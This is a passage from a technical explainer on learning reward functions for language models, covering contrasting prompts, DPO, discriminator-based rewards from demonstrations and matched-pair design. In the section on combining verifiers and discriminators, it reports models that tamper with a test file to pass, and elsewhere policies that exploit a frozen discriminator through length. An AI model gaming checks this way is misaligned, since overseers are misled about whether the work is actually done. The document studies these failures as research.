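For the kettle question, let π⁺ be the model with the shop's prompt and π⁻ the model without it. The probability that π⁺ produces Reply C and π⁻ produces Reply A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. C is therefore preferred in 86% of the pairs that contain both replies. The log of the odds is 1.83, which is the difference between their log-ratio rewards of 0.92 and −0.92.

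In about 16% of all sampled pairs, the reply labelled as preferred is the worse one according to this reward. The rate of these apparent mistakes shows how far apart the replies are, as does the rate of people's mistakes when they compare responses.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model itself, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. If the rejected replies come from the reference model, a β below 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect, as it did for the kettle replies. With β at 0.1, a common setting, Reply C's probability would rise from 50% under the prompt to over 99.9%, though training for a single pass over a limited set of pairs will usually stop far short of that.

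### RLCD and the method that added a margin

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used contrasting prompts to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to write harmless replies, helpful replies and story outlines. They started from about 40,000 conversations or story premises for each task. For harmlessness, the two prompts might differ only in describing the assistant's reply as harmless or harmful. They trained a reward model on the resulting pairs of outputs, then used it to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning.

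The main baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which both replies come from the same prompt and a language model picks the better one. The two replies are often about equally good, so a weak model's choice between them is mostly noise. The table also compares *RLCD* with fine-tuning on the replies from the positive prompt alone. People compared 200 pairs of outputs for each entry. Each entry lists *RLCD*'s score first, and the two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

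| Rival | Model that produced the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7 billion parameters | 5.62 / 3.38 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 5.97 / 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 billion | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.67 / 3.33 |
| RLAIF | 30 billion | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.76 / 4.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 billion | 4.80 / 4.20 | 5.72 / 3.28 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

The lead over RLAIF nearly disappeared with the larger model. Yang, Klein and colleagues also had the language model relabel their pairs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged that training on the original labels gave the more harmless output in 86% of comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model this fell to 55%, and for story outlines the new labels did better, winning 64%. Current models are far better judges than either, so a weak judge's difficulty with close comparisons is no longer much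 of a reason to use contrasting prompts. They are still useful for reward inference because the labels depend on how the prompt changes the model's output rather than on a judge's preferences.

The reward models agreed only modestly with human labels. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the one trained on the smaller model's data chose the preferred reply 52.4% of the time for harmlessness and 64.4% for helpfulness. RLAIF's reward model did so 35.6% and 60.6% of the time. Although the first reward model was barely better than chance on harmlessness, it still improved the model trained on it, perhaps because it had learned to recognise blatant harm and the human-labelled pairs differed in subtler ways.

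Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, combined the two approaches that Cai and colleagues distinguish. They sampled a pair under a positive prompt z⁺ and a negative prompt z⁻, and then scored it:

R = log( π(y⁺|x,z⁺) / π(y⁺|x,z⁻) ) − log( π(y⁻|x,z⁺) / π(y⁻|x,z⁻) )

R is large when the probabilities strongly support the label. Liu and colleagues trained with DPO but required the preferred reply to beat the rejected one by a margin that grew with R, up to a limit. Doubtful pairs therefore had less influence than clear ones. On safety questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the method's replies better than *RLCD*'s in 43% of cases and worse in 25%. Most of the benefit came from the contrasting prompts. The full method won 53% to 24% against a version that sampled both replies from the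 same prompt, but only 30% to 17% against a version without the margin.

The score worked well only on text that the model had written itself. On such pairs, its choice matched GPT-4's 77% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model and 82% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Asking the same models which reply was better gave 56% and 57%. On replies from an existing dataset, the score matched GPT-4 only 54% of the time with either model. The way the pairs were made may partly explain the good results. Most scores were above zero, so the score usually chose the reply from the positive prompt, and a rule that always chose that reply would also have matched GPT-4 fairly often. A score of this kind may be unreliable for a shop that wants to grade replies written by its human agents.

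### Limiting where the preference applies

In the earlier example, the manager's instruction was to apologise for late deliveries. If every training question is about a late delivery, the reward model may learn that apologies are good in general, and customers who ask about opening hours will get an apology too.

Stephan and colleagues addressed this problem for feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write questions to which the feedback applies, along with near misses, which are similar questions to which it does not apply. For the emoji feedback, a near miss might be a question about how long delivery usually takes. A third set of unrelated questions comes from an existing dataset. Where the feedback applies, the model revises its original reply to follow it, and training treats the revision as preferred and the original as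 rejected. For the other two sets, training holds the model to its original replies.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. The scores below measure how much more often the model followed the feedback where it applied, and how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply.

| Method | Change where the feedback applies | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
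| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised replies | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on the pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model badly overapplied the feedback when it was given in the prompt, even with an instruction to apply it only when relevant. Any reward inferred directly from that prompt's effect would include this overapplication. C3PO removed most of it, but also made the model somewhat worse at following the feedback where it should. Putting more weight on the near misses sharply reduced how well the model followed the feedback in those relevant cases.

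C3PO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. A developer training a reward model could get a similar effect by sampling both replies to a near miss from the unprompted model and picking at random which one to label as preferred. The loss is then lowest when the two replies get the same score, so the reward model learns neither to favor nor to penalize apologies on those questions.

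### The negative prompt decides what the reward measures

The implied reward uses the model under the negative prompt in place of the reference model, so the choice of negative prompt matters as much as the choice of reference did. Suppose that with the shop's prompt, 90% of replies are short, 90% are courteous and 80% cite policy, and that these qualities occur independently. The table gives the share of replies with each quality under three possible negative prompts, followed by the number of points the reward gives for that quality.

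| Negative prompt | Short | Courteous | Cites policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 3.6 points | 80%, 0.8 | 30%, 2.2 |
| The shop's prompt, but rude | 95%, −0.7 | 10%, 4.4 | 80%, 0 |
| The shop's prompt, but long | 10%, 4.4 | 90%, 0 | 90%, −0.8 |

The points are the natural log of a ratio of odds. The odds of a short reply are 9 to 1 with the shop's prompt and 1 to 4 without it, so the ratio is 36 and its log is about 3.6.

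With no negative prompt, the reward for courtesy is small because the model is polite anyway. With the rude prompt, the reward for courtesy is much larger and citing policy gets none, but short replies are also penalised because rude replies tend to be curt. With a negative prompt that asks for long replies, citing policy is penalised because a long reply has more room for it. The shop's prompt is the same in all three rows, so by choosing the negative prompt, the developer in effect chooses which of its qualities to reward.

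*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about models that handle images, where the choice of training pairs determined which reward the model learned. It also cites a text reward model trained on web pages without labels. In each pair, the preferred text was the real continuation of a passage, and the rejected text was a continuation taken from elsewhere in the batch. Such pairs can teach a model whether a continuation fits its opening, but they contain little information about whether it is courteous.

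Recent uses of contrasting prompts mostly train a language model directly, and the two sources of replies often differ in more than the prompt. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a large model with a written description of the desired character produces the preferred replies, and a small model without it produces the rejected ones. A reward fitted to those pairs would also favour the large model's vocabulary, knowledge and habits, none of which came from the description, though this may suit the goal of improving the small model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner contrast. To teach refusals of unsafe requests, the model's developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a system prompt, and adopted the latter, so both replies in a pair came from one model.

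*G-Zero* (2026) pairs an answer that a model wrote with a hint and one it wrote without the hint, and keeps pairs where the measured gap is relatively small, on the grounds that a model learns little from pairs it can already tell apart. Yang, Klein and colleagues wanted the replies to differ widely so that the labels would be right. The difference in approach makes sense if labels are now more reliable.

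A developer who wants to know what a reward measures has to consider the negative prompt as well as the positive one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred replies drives performance and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less, which seems to suggest that the negative prompt is less important. But that result is about how good the trained model becomes, and a model can improve from excellent preferred replies whatever they are paired with.

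### Keeping length and tone out of the pairs

Yang, Klein and colleagues recommend that the two prompts differ as much as possible in the desired quality and as little as possible in wording. In their experience, similar wording often mattered more. Changing one word, such as "harmless" to "harmful", leaves fewer accidental differences for the reward model to learn.

However, matched prompts can still produce replies that differ in unintended ways, such as length. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model fine-tuned on positive replies answered "The light bulb", while the *RLCD* model wrote more than 100 words. Yang, Klein and colleagues present the long answer as clearly more comprehensive, and it is. But if helpful replies in the training pairs were usually longer, a reward that simply favored longer replies could have led to much the same answer.

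A developer can reduce such accidents by filtering the pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) drops any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter still allows small, consistent differences. If courteous replies were always 20% longer, every pair would pass and length would predict the label perfectly. It's safer to sample several replies under each prompt and choose pairs so that the preferred reply is longer about half the time. Other cues have to be handled separately. *RightDiff* (2026) uses pairs of programs with and without deliberately introduced bugs, with comments about the errors removed so that a model can't find the bug by reading them.

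Tone is harder to match than length. A language model can rewrite a single reply to change only the quality of interest, keeping the facts and the length the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such pairs to test existing reward models. Compared with people, the models greatly overvalued jargon and vague statements, and they also overvalued length and flattery. The support desk could train on similar pairs, but the rewriting model may leave traces of its own style in every reply it revises. Rewriting both replies would put those traces on both sides of the pair.

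Removing one accidental cue can also make another more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a standard reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a real fix from such a substitution, because the problem appears only in the replies that optimisation produces. Their experiment is indirect evidence about matching pairs, since they penalised length in the reward instead. It still suggests that a shop that has balanced its pairs for length should optimise a model against the reward and check what else changes.

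Whether a difference in length is incidental depends on what the manager wanted. If that was brevity, matching the pairs on length would remove the quality the reward was supposed to capture.

### Choosing between an output layer and the model's own probabilities

In theory, a reward model trained on contrasting outputs converges to the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two sources assign to a reply. In practice, it is trained on a limited number of pairs and has to score replies that are not in its training data. The way it computes a score affects how well it generalizes to those replies.

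Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why earlier work had found implicit reward models worse than explicit ones at ranking new replies. They compared the two kinds, starting from the same language model and training on the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model has a dedicated output layer that computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's hidden representation of the question and reply. An implicit reward model instead uses the model's own probability for the reply. Its reward is β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much that probability has changed since training began.

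Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. For correct answers to beat incorrect ones by a margin δ, their total probability need grow by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, that factor is 7.4, so an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance can become recognisably correct while remaining practically impossible to generate. This refutes a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must make correct answers more probable to score them highly, and so must learn to write them, which is often harder than recognising them.

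An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, and it is easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, yet the implicit model couldn't generate a single valid route.

Their own explanation comes from how one training step changes the score of a reply outside the training set. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is then proportional to

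h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺, h⁻ and h_new are the representations of the preferred, rejected and new replies. Suppose the preferred reply "Sorry" has the representation (1, 0.2), the rejected reply "No" has (−1, 0.1), and "Apologies" has (0.8, 0.3). The difference between the first two is (2, 0.1), and its product with the third is 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.63. The score of "Apologies" rises because the network represents it much like "Sorry", although the two share no tokens.

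Training an implicit reward model on the same pair raises its preference for the token "Sorry" and lowers it for "No", but does not change the reward gap between two tokens outside the training data, such as "Apologies" and "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token replies, an implicit reward model remains at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, however long it trains. With longer replies, its accuracy can fall below chance. When two tokens could each replace the other, making one more likely can lower the reward of the other, so a paraphrase of a preferred reply may lose reward during training.

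This happened in a small experiment where explicit and implicit reward models learned from four replies that agreed with a statement, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always preferred the replies that disagreed.

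Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The hidden representations were free to change, so the theory's main assumption no longer held. The table gives average accuracy in choosing the better of two replies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
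| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were clearly better when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. Razin and colleagues think ordinary chat test pairs also fit this category, since they resemble the training pairs in content but not in phrasing. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better, by ten points in one case, and the theory does not explain why. The researchers also tested two other possible causes of the gap, but the explicit models kept their advantage both when given the representations of every intermediate token and when the reference model was removed from the implicit reward.

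*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests reward models on varied preferences. An implicit reward from a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4% on it, while two explicit reward models built on the same base scored 64.7% and 68.0%. This result is consistent with Razin and colleagues' matched comparison, but it is weaker evidence because the models had different training data.

For the support desk, these results favour an output layer. Customers phrase things in many ways, the shop may want to score replies from another model or from its staff, and a translated reply should get about the same score as the original. Explicit models also separated good and bad replies by wider margins relative to the spread of their scores, which earlier work had linked to easier reinforcement learning. To use the reward for a different kind of task, such as checking refund calculations, the shop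 would have to try both kinds of model.

The theory does not apply directly to a log-ratio taken from a prompt, because nobody trains the model on pairs, so no training step can move a paraphrase's score in the wrong direction. Still, Liu and colleagues got near-chance results on text from other sources, which suggests caution. A developer who can read the model's probabilities may do best to use the log-ratio for replies the model has just written and train an output layer for everything else.

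## Learning a reward by comparing demonstrations with the model's own outputs

Contrasting prompts work only if someone has written a prompt that asks for the wanted quality. Suppose the shop has only a file of replies that its best agents wrote to real customers. It can treat these demonstrations as the preferred replies and the model's own replies to the same customers as the rejected ones.

The usual procedure is a loop:

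1. Sample replies from the model to the questions in the file.
2. Train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is a demonstration and not one of the model's.
3. Use the discriminator's score as a reward and update the model, usually with a KL penalty.
4. Sample from the updated model, refit the discriminator and repeat.

The loop follows generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

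### What an ideal discriminator measures

Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the shop's agents write reply y to question x, and π(y|x) the probability that the current model does. The discriminator gives each reply a probability D of being a demonstration. Training maximises the average of log D over demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the model's replies. A single reply contributes

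ρ log D + π log(1 − D)

This is highest where ρ/D = π/(1 − D), so the ideal discriminator is D* = ρ / (ρ + π). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use this result to work out what different rewards built from D make a model match. The log-odds of the ideal discriminator are

log( D* / (1 − D*) ) = log ρ(y|x) − log π(y|x)

This has the same form as the log-ratio reward, with the demonstrator in place of the prompted model and the current model in place of the reference model. The demonstrator's probability of writing a particular reply is unknown, so the discriminator has to estimate the ratio from samples.

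Suppose the shop's agents would write Replies A, B and C to the kettle question with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows the ideal log-odds as the model changes during training.

| Stage of training | Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Partway | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | −0.56 | 0 | 0.36 |
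| Matches the agents | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overshoots | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.41 | −0.34 |

As in self-distillation, the reward shrinks as the model approaches its target. Once the model matches the target, the discriminator gives every reply a probability of 0.5 and cannot rank them. If the model overshoots, the reward changes sign, although the shop still wants the same thing.

In theory, the developer could skip the refitting, because training on the rewards in the first row, with β at 1, already gives the agents' probabilities. But the first discriminator was trained only on demonstrations and the kinds of replies the original model writes. Training may lead the model to write other kinds of replies, and the discriminator's scores for those are extrapolations.

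### Recognising the author instead of the quality

A discriminator will use any difference that helps it distinguish the demonstrations from the model's outputs. If the shop's agents sign off with their initials and the model never does, the initials alone are enough to tell their replies apart, and the reward may favour initials over courtesy.

Sun and van der Schaar tried to avoid this in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024). They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on the demonstrations, then trained a discriminator to tell the copy's outputs from those of the original. They kept it fixed and used it to choose the best of several responses. Both sets of outputs come from versions of one model, which removes many accidental differences. However, the reward can contain only what the fine-tuned copy learned. An ideal discriminator's log-odds are the log-ratio of the probabilities that the copy and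 the original assign to a response, which a developer with both models could compute directly.

Fanconi and colleagues changed the labels instead. They labeled the model's own solutions as positive when the final answers matched the expert's, and they added expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped arithmetic sign, to the negative examples. The positive and negative examples therefore both include text in the model's style and text in the expert's style.

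The labels greatly affected the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. When the discriminator learned only to distinguish expert solutions from the model's own, the trained model solved 31% of problems. Labelling solutions by whether they agreed with the expert's answer raised this to 56%. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the negative examples also included the corrupted solutions. Its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in the last version. Adding the corrupted solutions hardly changed accuracy, but it increased the gain from choosing the best of 16 solutions from 8 points to 18.

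The support desk could also use corrupted demonstrations. A demonstration changed only to give the wrong return period would train the discriminator not to reward a reply for matching the shop's style alone.

### PARED and its eight features

Another way to keep a discriminator away from initials and formatting is to hide the text from it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each response to eight numbers before the discriminator sees it. They call the method PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. The numbers are:

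- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, which a separate language model assigns
- the response's length in tokens
- five proportions showing how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, which an algorithm finds by grouping words that occur together

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is log D. A developer can read the weight on each term, but the five topics have no names, so someone has to work out what they mean.

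GPT-5.1 generated the demonstrations by responding to conversations from a public dataset. It was given a hidden prompt either to write for adults or to give stricter, age-appropriate answers for children. Each audience had 2,000 responses and its own discriminator.

Wiliński and colleagues first tested how well the discriminators separated these demonstrations from the outputs of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random model output. The AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Much of this separation probably reflects the difference between the two models, since the AUC was only 0.676 when both sets of outputs came from GPT-5.1, one with the audience prompts and one with a neutral prompt.

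They then used the scores to choose the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B. A language model judge compared the chosen response with another of the 16, picked at random. The chosen response won 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (54.1% for adults and 62.7% for children). The adult result could be due to chance. A high AUC may not help much here, because telling one author from another is easier than ranking 16 similar responses by the same author.

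Training with the reward had a larger effect. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, beat its original version after each kind of training, again excluding ties. "Quality scores" means training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

| Demonstrations | Training | Starting model | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Fine-tuning | Original | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
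| 4,000 | DPO | Original | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| 4,000 | Quality scores | Original | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| 4,000 | PARED | Original | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| 4,000 | DPO | Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| 4,000 | Quality scores | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| 4,000 | PARED | Fine-tuned | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| 500 | Fine-tuning | Original | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 500 | PARED | Original | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
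| 500 | PARED | Fine-tuned | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning followed by PARED did best for both audiences. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning from either starting point, and fine-tuning did not improve the adult responses.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the demonstrations. Two of the eight features are quality scores from another model, so PARED starts with a lot of information about quality that didn't come from the demonstrations. When training started from the original Qwen model, using those two scores alone worked just as well as PARED. When it started from the fine-tuned model, using them alone worked much worse, which suggests that the demonstrations helped in weighting the features. But with Gemma 3 4B, another small model, the order after fine-tuning was reversed,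 with the quality scores alone reaching 75.9% and PARED 61.8%.

PARED's best result also doesn't fit the idea that the model improves by becoming more like the demonstrations. After Qwen was fine-tuned, the discriminator could barely tell its responses from GPT-5.1's (AUC 0.52). Further training with PARED roughly tripled a measure of the distance between their features, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, yet the judge rated Qwen's responses higher. When PARED training started from the original Qwen model instead, the distance fell by 69%, as the theory predicts.

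### Freezing or refitting the discriminator

Wiliński and colleagues got those results by refitting the discriminator throughout training. When they instead froze it after the first fit, the fine-tuned Qwen model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, which means the discriminator rated the model's responses above the demonstrations more than nine times out of ten. The model's win rate against the original fell from 79.0% before this training to 58.1%.

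This happened because length had positive weights in both discriminators. For adults, lengthening a response from 532 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the odds that it was a demonstration by about 11, leaving aside interactions with the other features. Nothing in the first fit trained the discriminator to treat 1,480 tokens as too long. The KL penalty constrained the policy only weakly because β was only 0.01. The best policy under that objective multiplies each response's starting probability by D to the power of 100, so the multiplier for a response with D at 0.9 is about 130,000 times the multiplier for one with D at 0.8.

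With refitting, the average length rose only to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. As responses grew longer, length became evidence that the model had written them, so the reward for length fell. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen discriminator and 84.6% for the refitted one. But someone has to suspect length before removing it, whereas refitting may also correct a shortcut that nobody thought of.

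Refitting the discriminator produces a series of rewards. The last may be the least useful to keep, because it captures only the differences that remain at the end of training. The first captures how the demonstrations differ from an ordinary model's outputs, which is closer to what a shop would want to inspect or reuse, but it is the easiest to exploit. One compromise is to keep old outputs in the discriminator's training data. PARED gives the first batch of data half the weight in each refit. In the kettle example, if half of the model outputs come from the original model and half from a model that matches the agents, Reply C still has a reward of 0.36.

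*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a model on learned rewards and varies the strength of the updates according to the difficulty of the data and the gap between rewards.

### Comparing two answers when no verifier exists

Many tasks have no verifier (a program that can check an answer), and some are too complicated to capture with a few features. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a language model as the discriminator and lets it reason before it decides. In this method, called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), the same network answers questions and, as the discriminator, tries to identify the expert's answers.

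Judging one answer at a time worked poorly because, as the model approaches the expert's level, the critic can only guess, and the model's rewards become random. RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, and the critic either picks one as the expert's or calls a tie. A correct choice earns it 1 point, and a tie earned about 0.55 in the experiments. If the answers are indistinguishable, guessing earns 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by calling a tie. The model then receives a fixed reward instead of a random one.

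The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning that uses a verifier. Poetry has no verifier, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with the expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
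| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO scored 41.3% on the mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% without the option of a tie. It fell to 35.4% when the critic didn't train on a store of past answers, because the model cycled through a few tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

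RARO does not quite learn a reward function as defined earlier, because its critic scores an answer only in comparison with another. A new customer's question comes with no expert reply to compare against, but the support desk could still use the critic to run a knockout tournament among several of the model's replies. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov did this with mathematics solutions, and with 16 solutions per problem it raised the smaller model's accuracy to 53.6%.

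The critic is also hard to inspect, even though it explains its choices. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov found it difficult to extract a short, stable set of criteria from the explanations, and the critic could prefer very different answers at different points in training. They also saw rewards oscillate when the model was learning to write poems, which they note could reflect real ambiguity, since many styles of poem are equally good, or unstable training.

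### Using demonstrations alongside a verifier

Sometimes a program can check part of what matters. The shop could check that a reply states the correct return period, for example, and leave tone to the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues combine the two in Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or VARL, by multiplying them:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D

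Multiplying the result of the check by D gives a wrong answer zero reward, however much it resembles a demonstration. D is always between 0 and 1, so a reply that passes the check never gets less reward than one that fails. With the log-odds in place of D, it could. At the start of training on the kettle question, the model's average log-odds are −0.27, so a reply that passed would get less reward on average than one that failed.

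In one experiment, models repaired faulty programs, with human-written fixes as demonstrations. Training on the verifier alone led a model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while making small edits, as people do. Training on the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, because the discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not what makes them work.

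In another experiment, models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also pass by tampering with the test file. Models trained on demonstrations and then with the verifier alone tampered in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, tampering rose briefly and then fell to 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to use it to identify the model's outputs. Only one in ten demonstrations involved tampering. If most had, the same discriminator could have encouraged it.

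### One score for a reply or one for every token

Fanconi and colleagues' reward has three versions. The sparse version scores a solution only at its last token, the interval version every 15 tokens, and the dense version at every token. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on each version, with fine-tuning for comparison.

| Training | Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | General science, Qwen2.5-7B | General science, Llama 3.1 8B |
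|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1% | 76.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Sparse reward | 85.8% | 90.4% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| Interval reward | 78.8% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| Dense reward | 38.4% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% |

The sparse reward performed best of the three in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the science questions, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, a problem that was more common with denser rewards. The discriminator's accuracy is not a reliable check for this problem, because it falls towards 50% whether the model has matched the expert or only learned to confuse the discriminator.

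Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense reward's instability to mistakes at individual tokens, which add noise to training. The discriminator processes text from left to right, so at the twentieth token of a long solution it scores the whole solution from only the first twenty tokens. A dense reward averages many of these early scores, while a sparse reward uses only the score at the end.

The largest reranking gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense reward on arithmetic, where the model scored 38.4% after training. Reranking raised its score to 55.7%, still well below fine-tuning.

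Dense rewards are better for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The interval reward's best result was 86.1%, but chance alone would give 56%. The best dense reward found the error to within one token 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. A sparse reward can't locate an error within a reply, but it doesn't require dividing the reply's score among its tokens.

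### Recovering the objective of a trained model

The demonstrator can also be another language model whose training objective is unknown. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested reward recovery on models whose objective they knew. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward by comparing the trained models' non-toxic outputs with toxic outputs from before this training.

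The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen model's hidden representation. If x is the score of the non-toxic text minus that of the toxic text, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ordering counts twice as much as a correct one with the same score gap. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic. Training fresh copies of the models with these rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward had. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

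This was easier than auditing an unfamiliar model, because Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the objective concerned toxicity and chose the pairs accordingly. Someone who doesn't know the objective would have to guess which outputs to compare, and might recover only the part they were looking for. The method also depends on the original training having worked. When it had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward classified sentences no better than chance, and training on that reward increased toxicity.

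Saving the reward after each of 60 passes through the data produced 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because each reward might represent a different human preference and a developer can choose among them. But the outputs contain no evidence for preferring one reward over another. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops.

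### How many rewards to consider

A discriminator can express only some rewards, and choosing which ones may be the most important decision in this approach. PARED's discriminator does no better than guessing when the features of the model's responses have the same averages, average squares and average products as those of the demonstrations. Its reward then can't move the model any closer to the demonstrations, even if the texts are still very different.

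For example, suppose the shop's agents always write 40 words. A model that writes 10 words half the time and 70 words the other half has the same average length, so a discriminator that used only length could not distinguish the two. Adding the square of the length makes this possible, because the average square is 1,600 for the agents and 2,500 for the model.

Extra terms don't help when a quality is missing from the features. If the agents write short replies except when a kettle gives electric shocks, a discriminator with features for length and danger can learn the exception through a term that multiplies the two. Without the danger feature, it can only learn one preference about length for all customers. The weights would be just as easy to interpret, but the reward would be wrong for the customers in danger, who matter most.

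A network that reads the full text could represent this exception, but it could also represent countless rules based on initials, punctuation or favourite phrases. With a few dozen demonstrations, many of these rules would separate the agents from the model perfectly, and the data would not be enough to tell which one the shop cared about. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung widely in length. Replacing each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone made training steadier and produced stories that did better with the judge.

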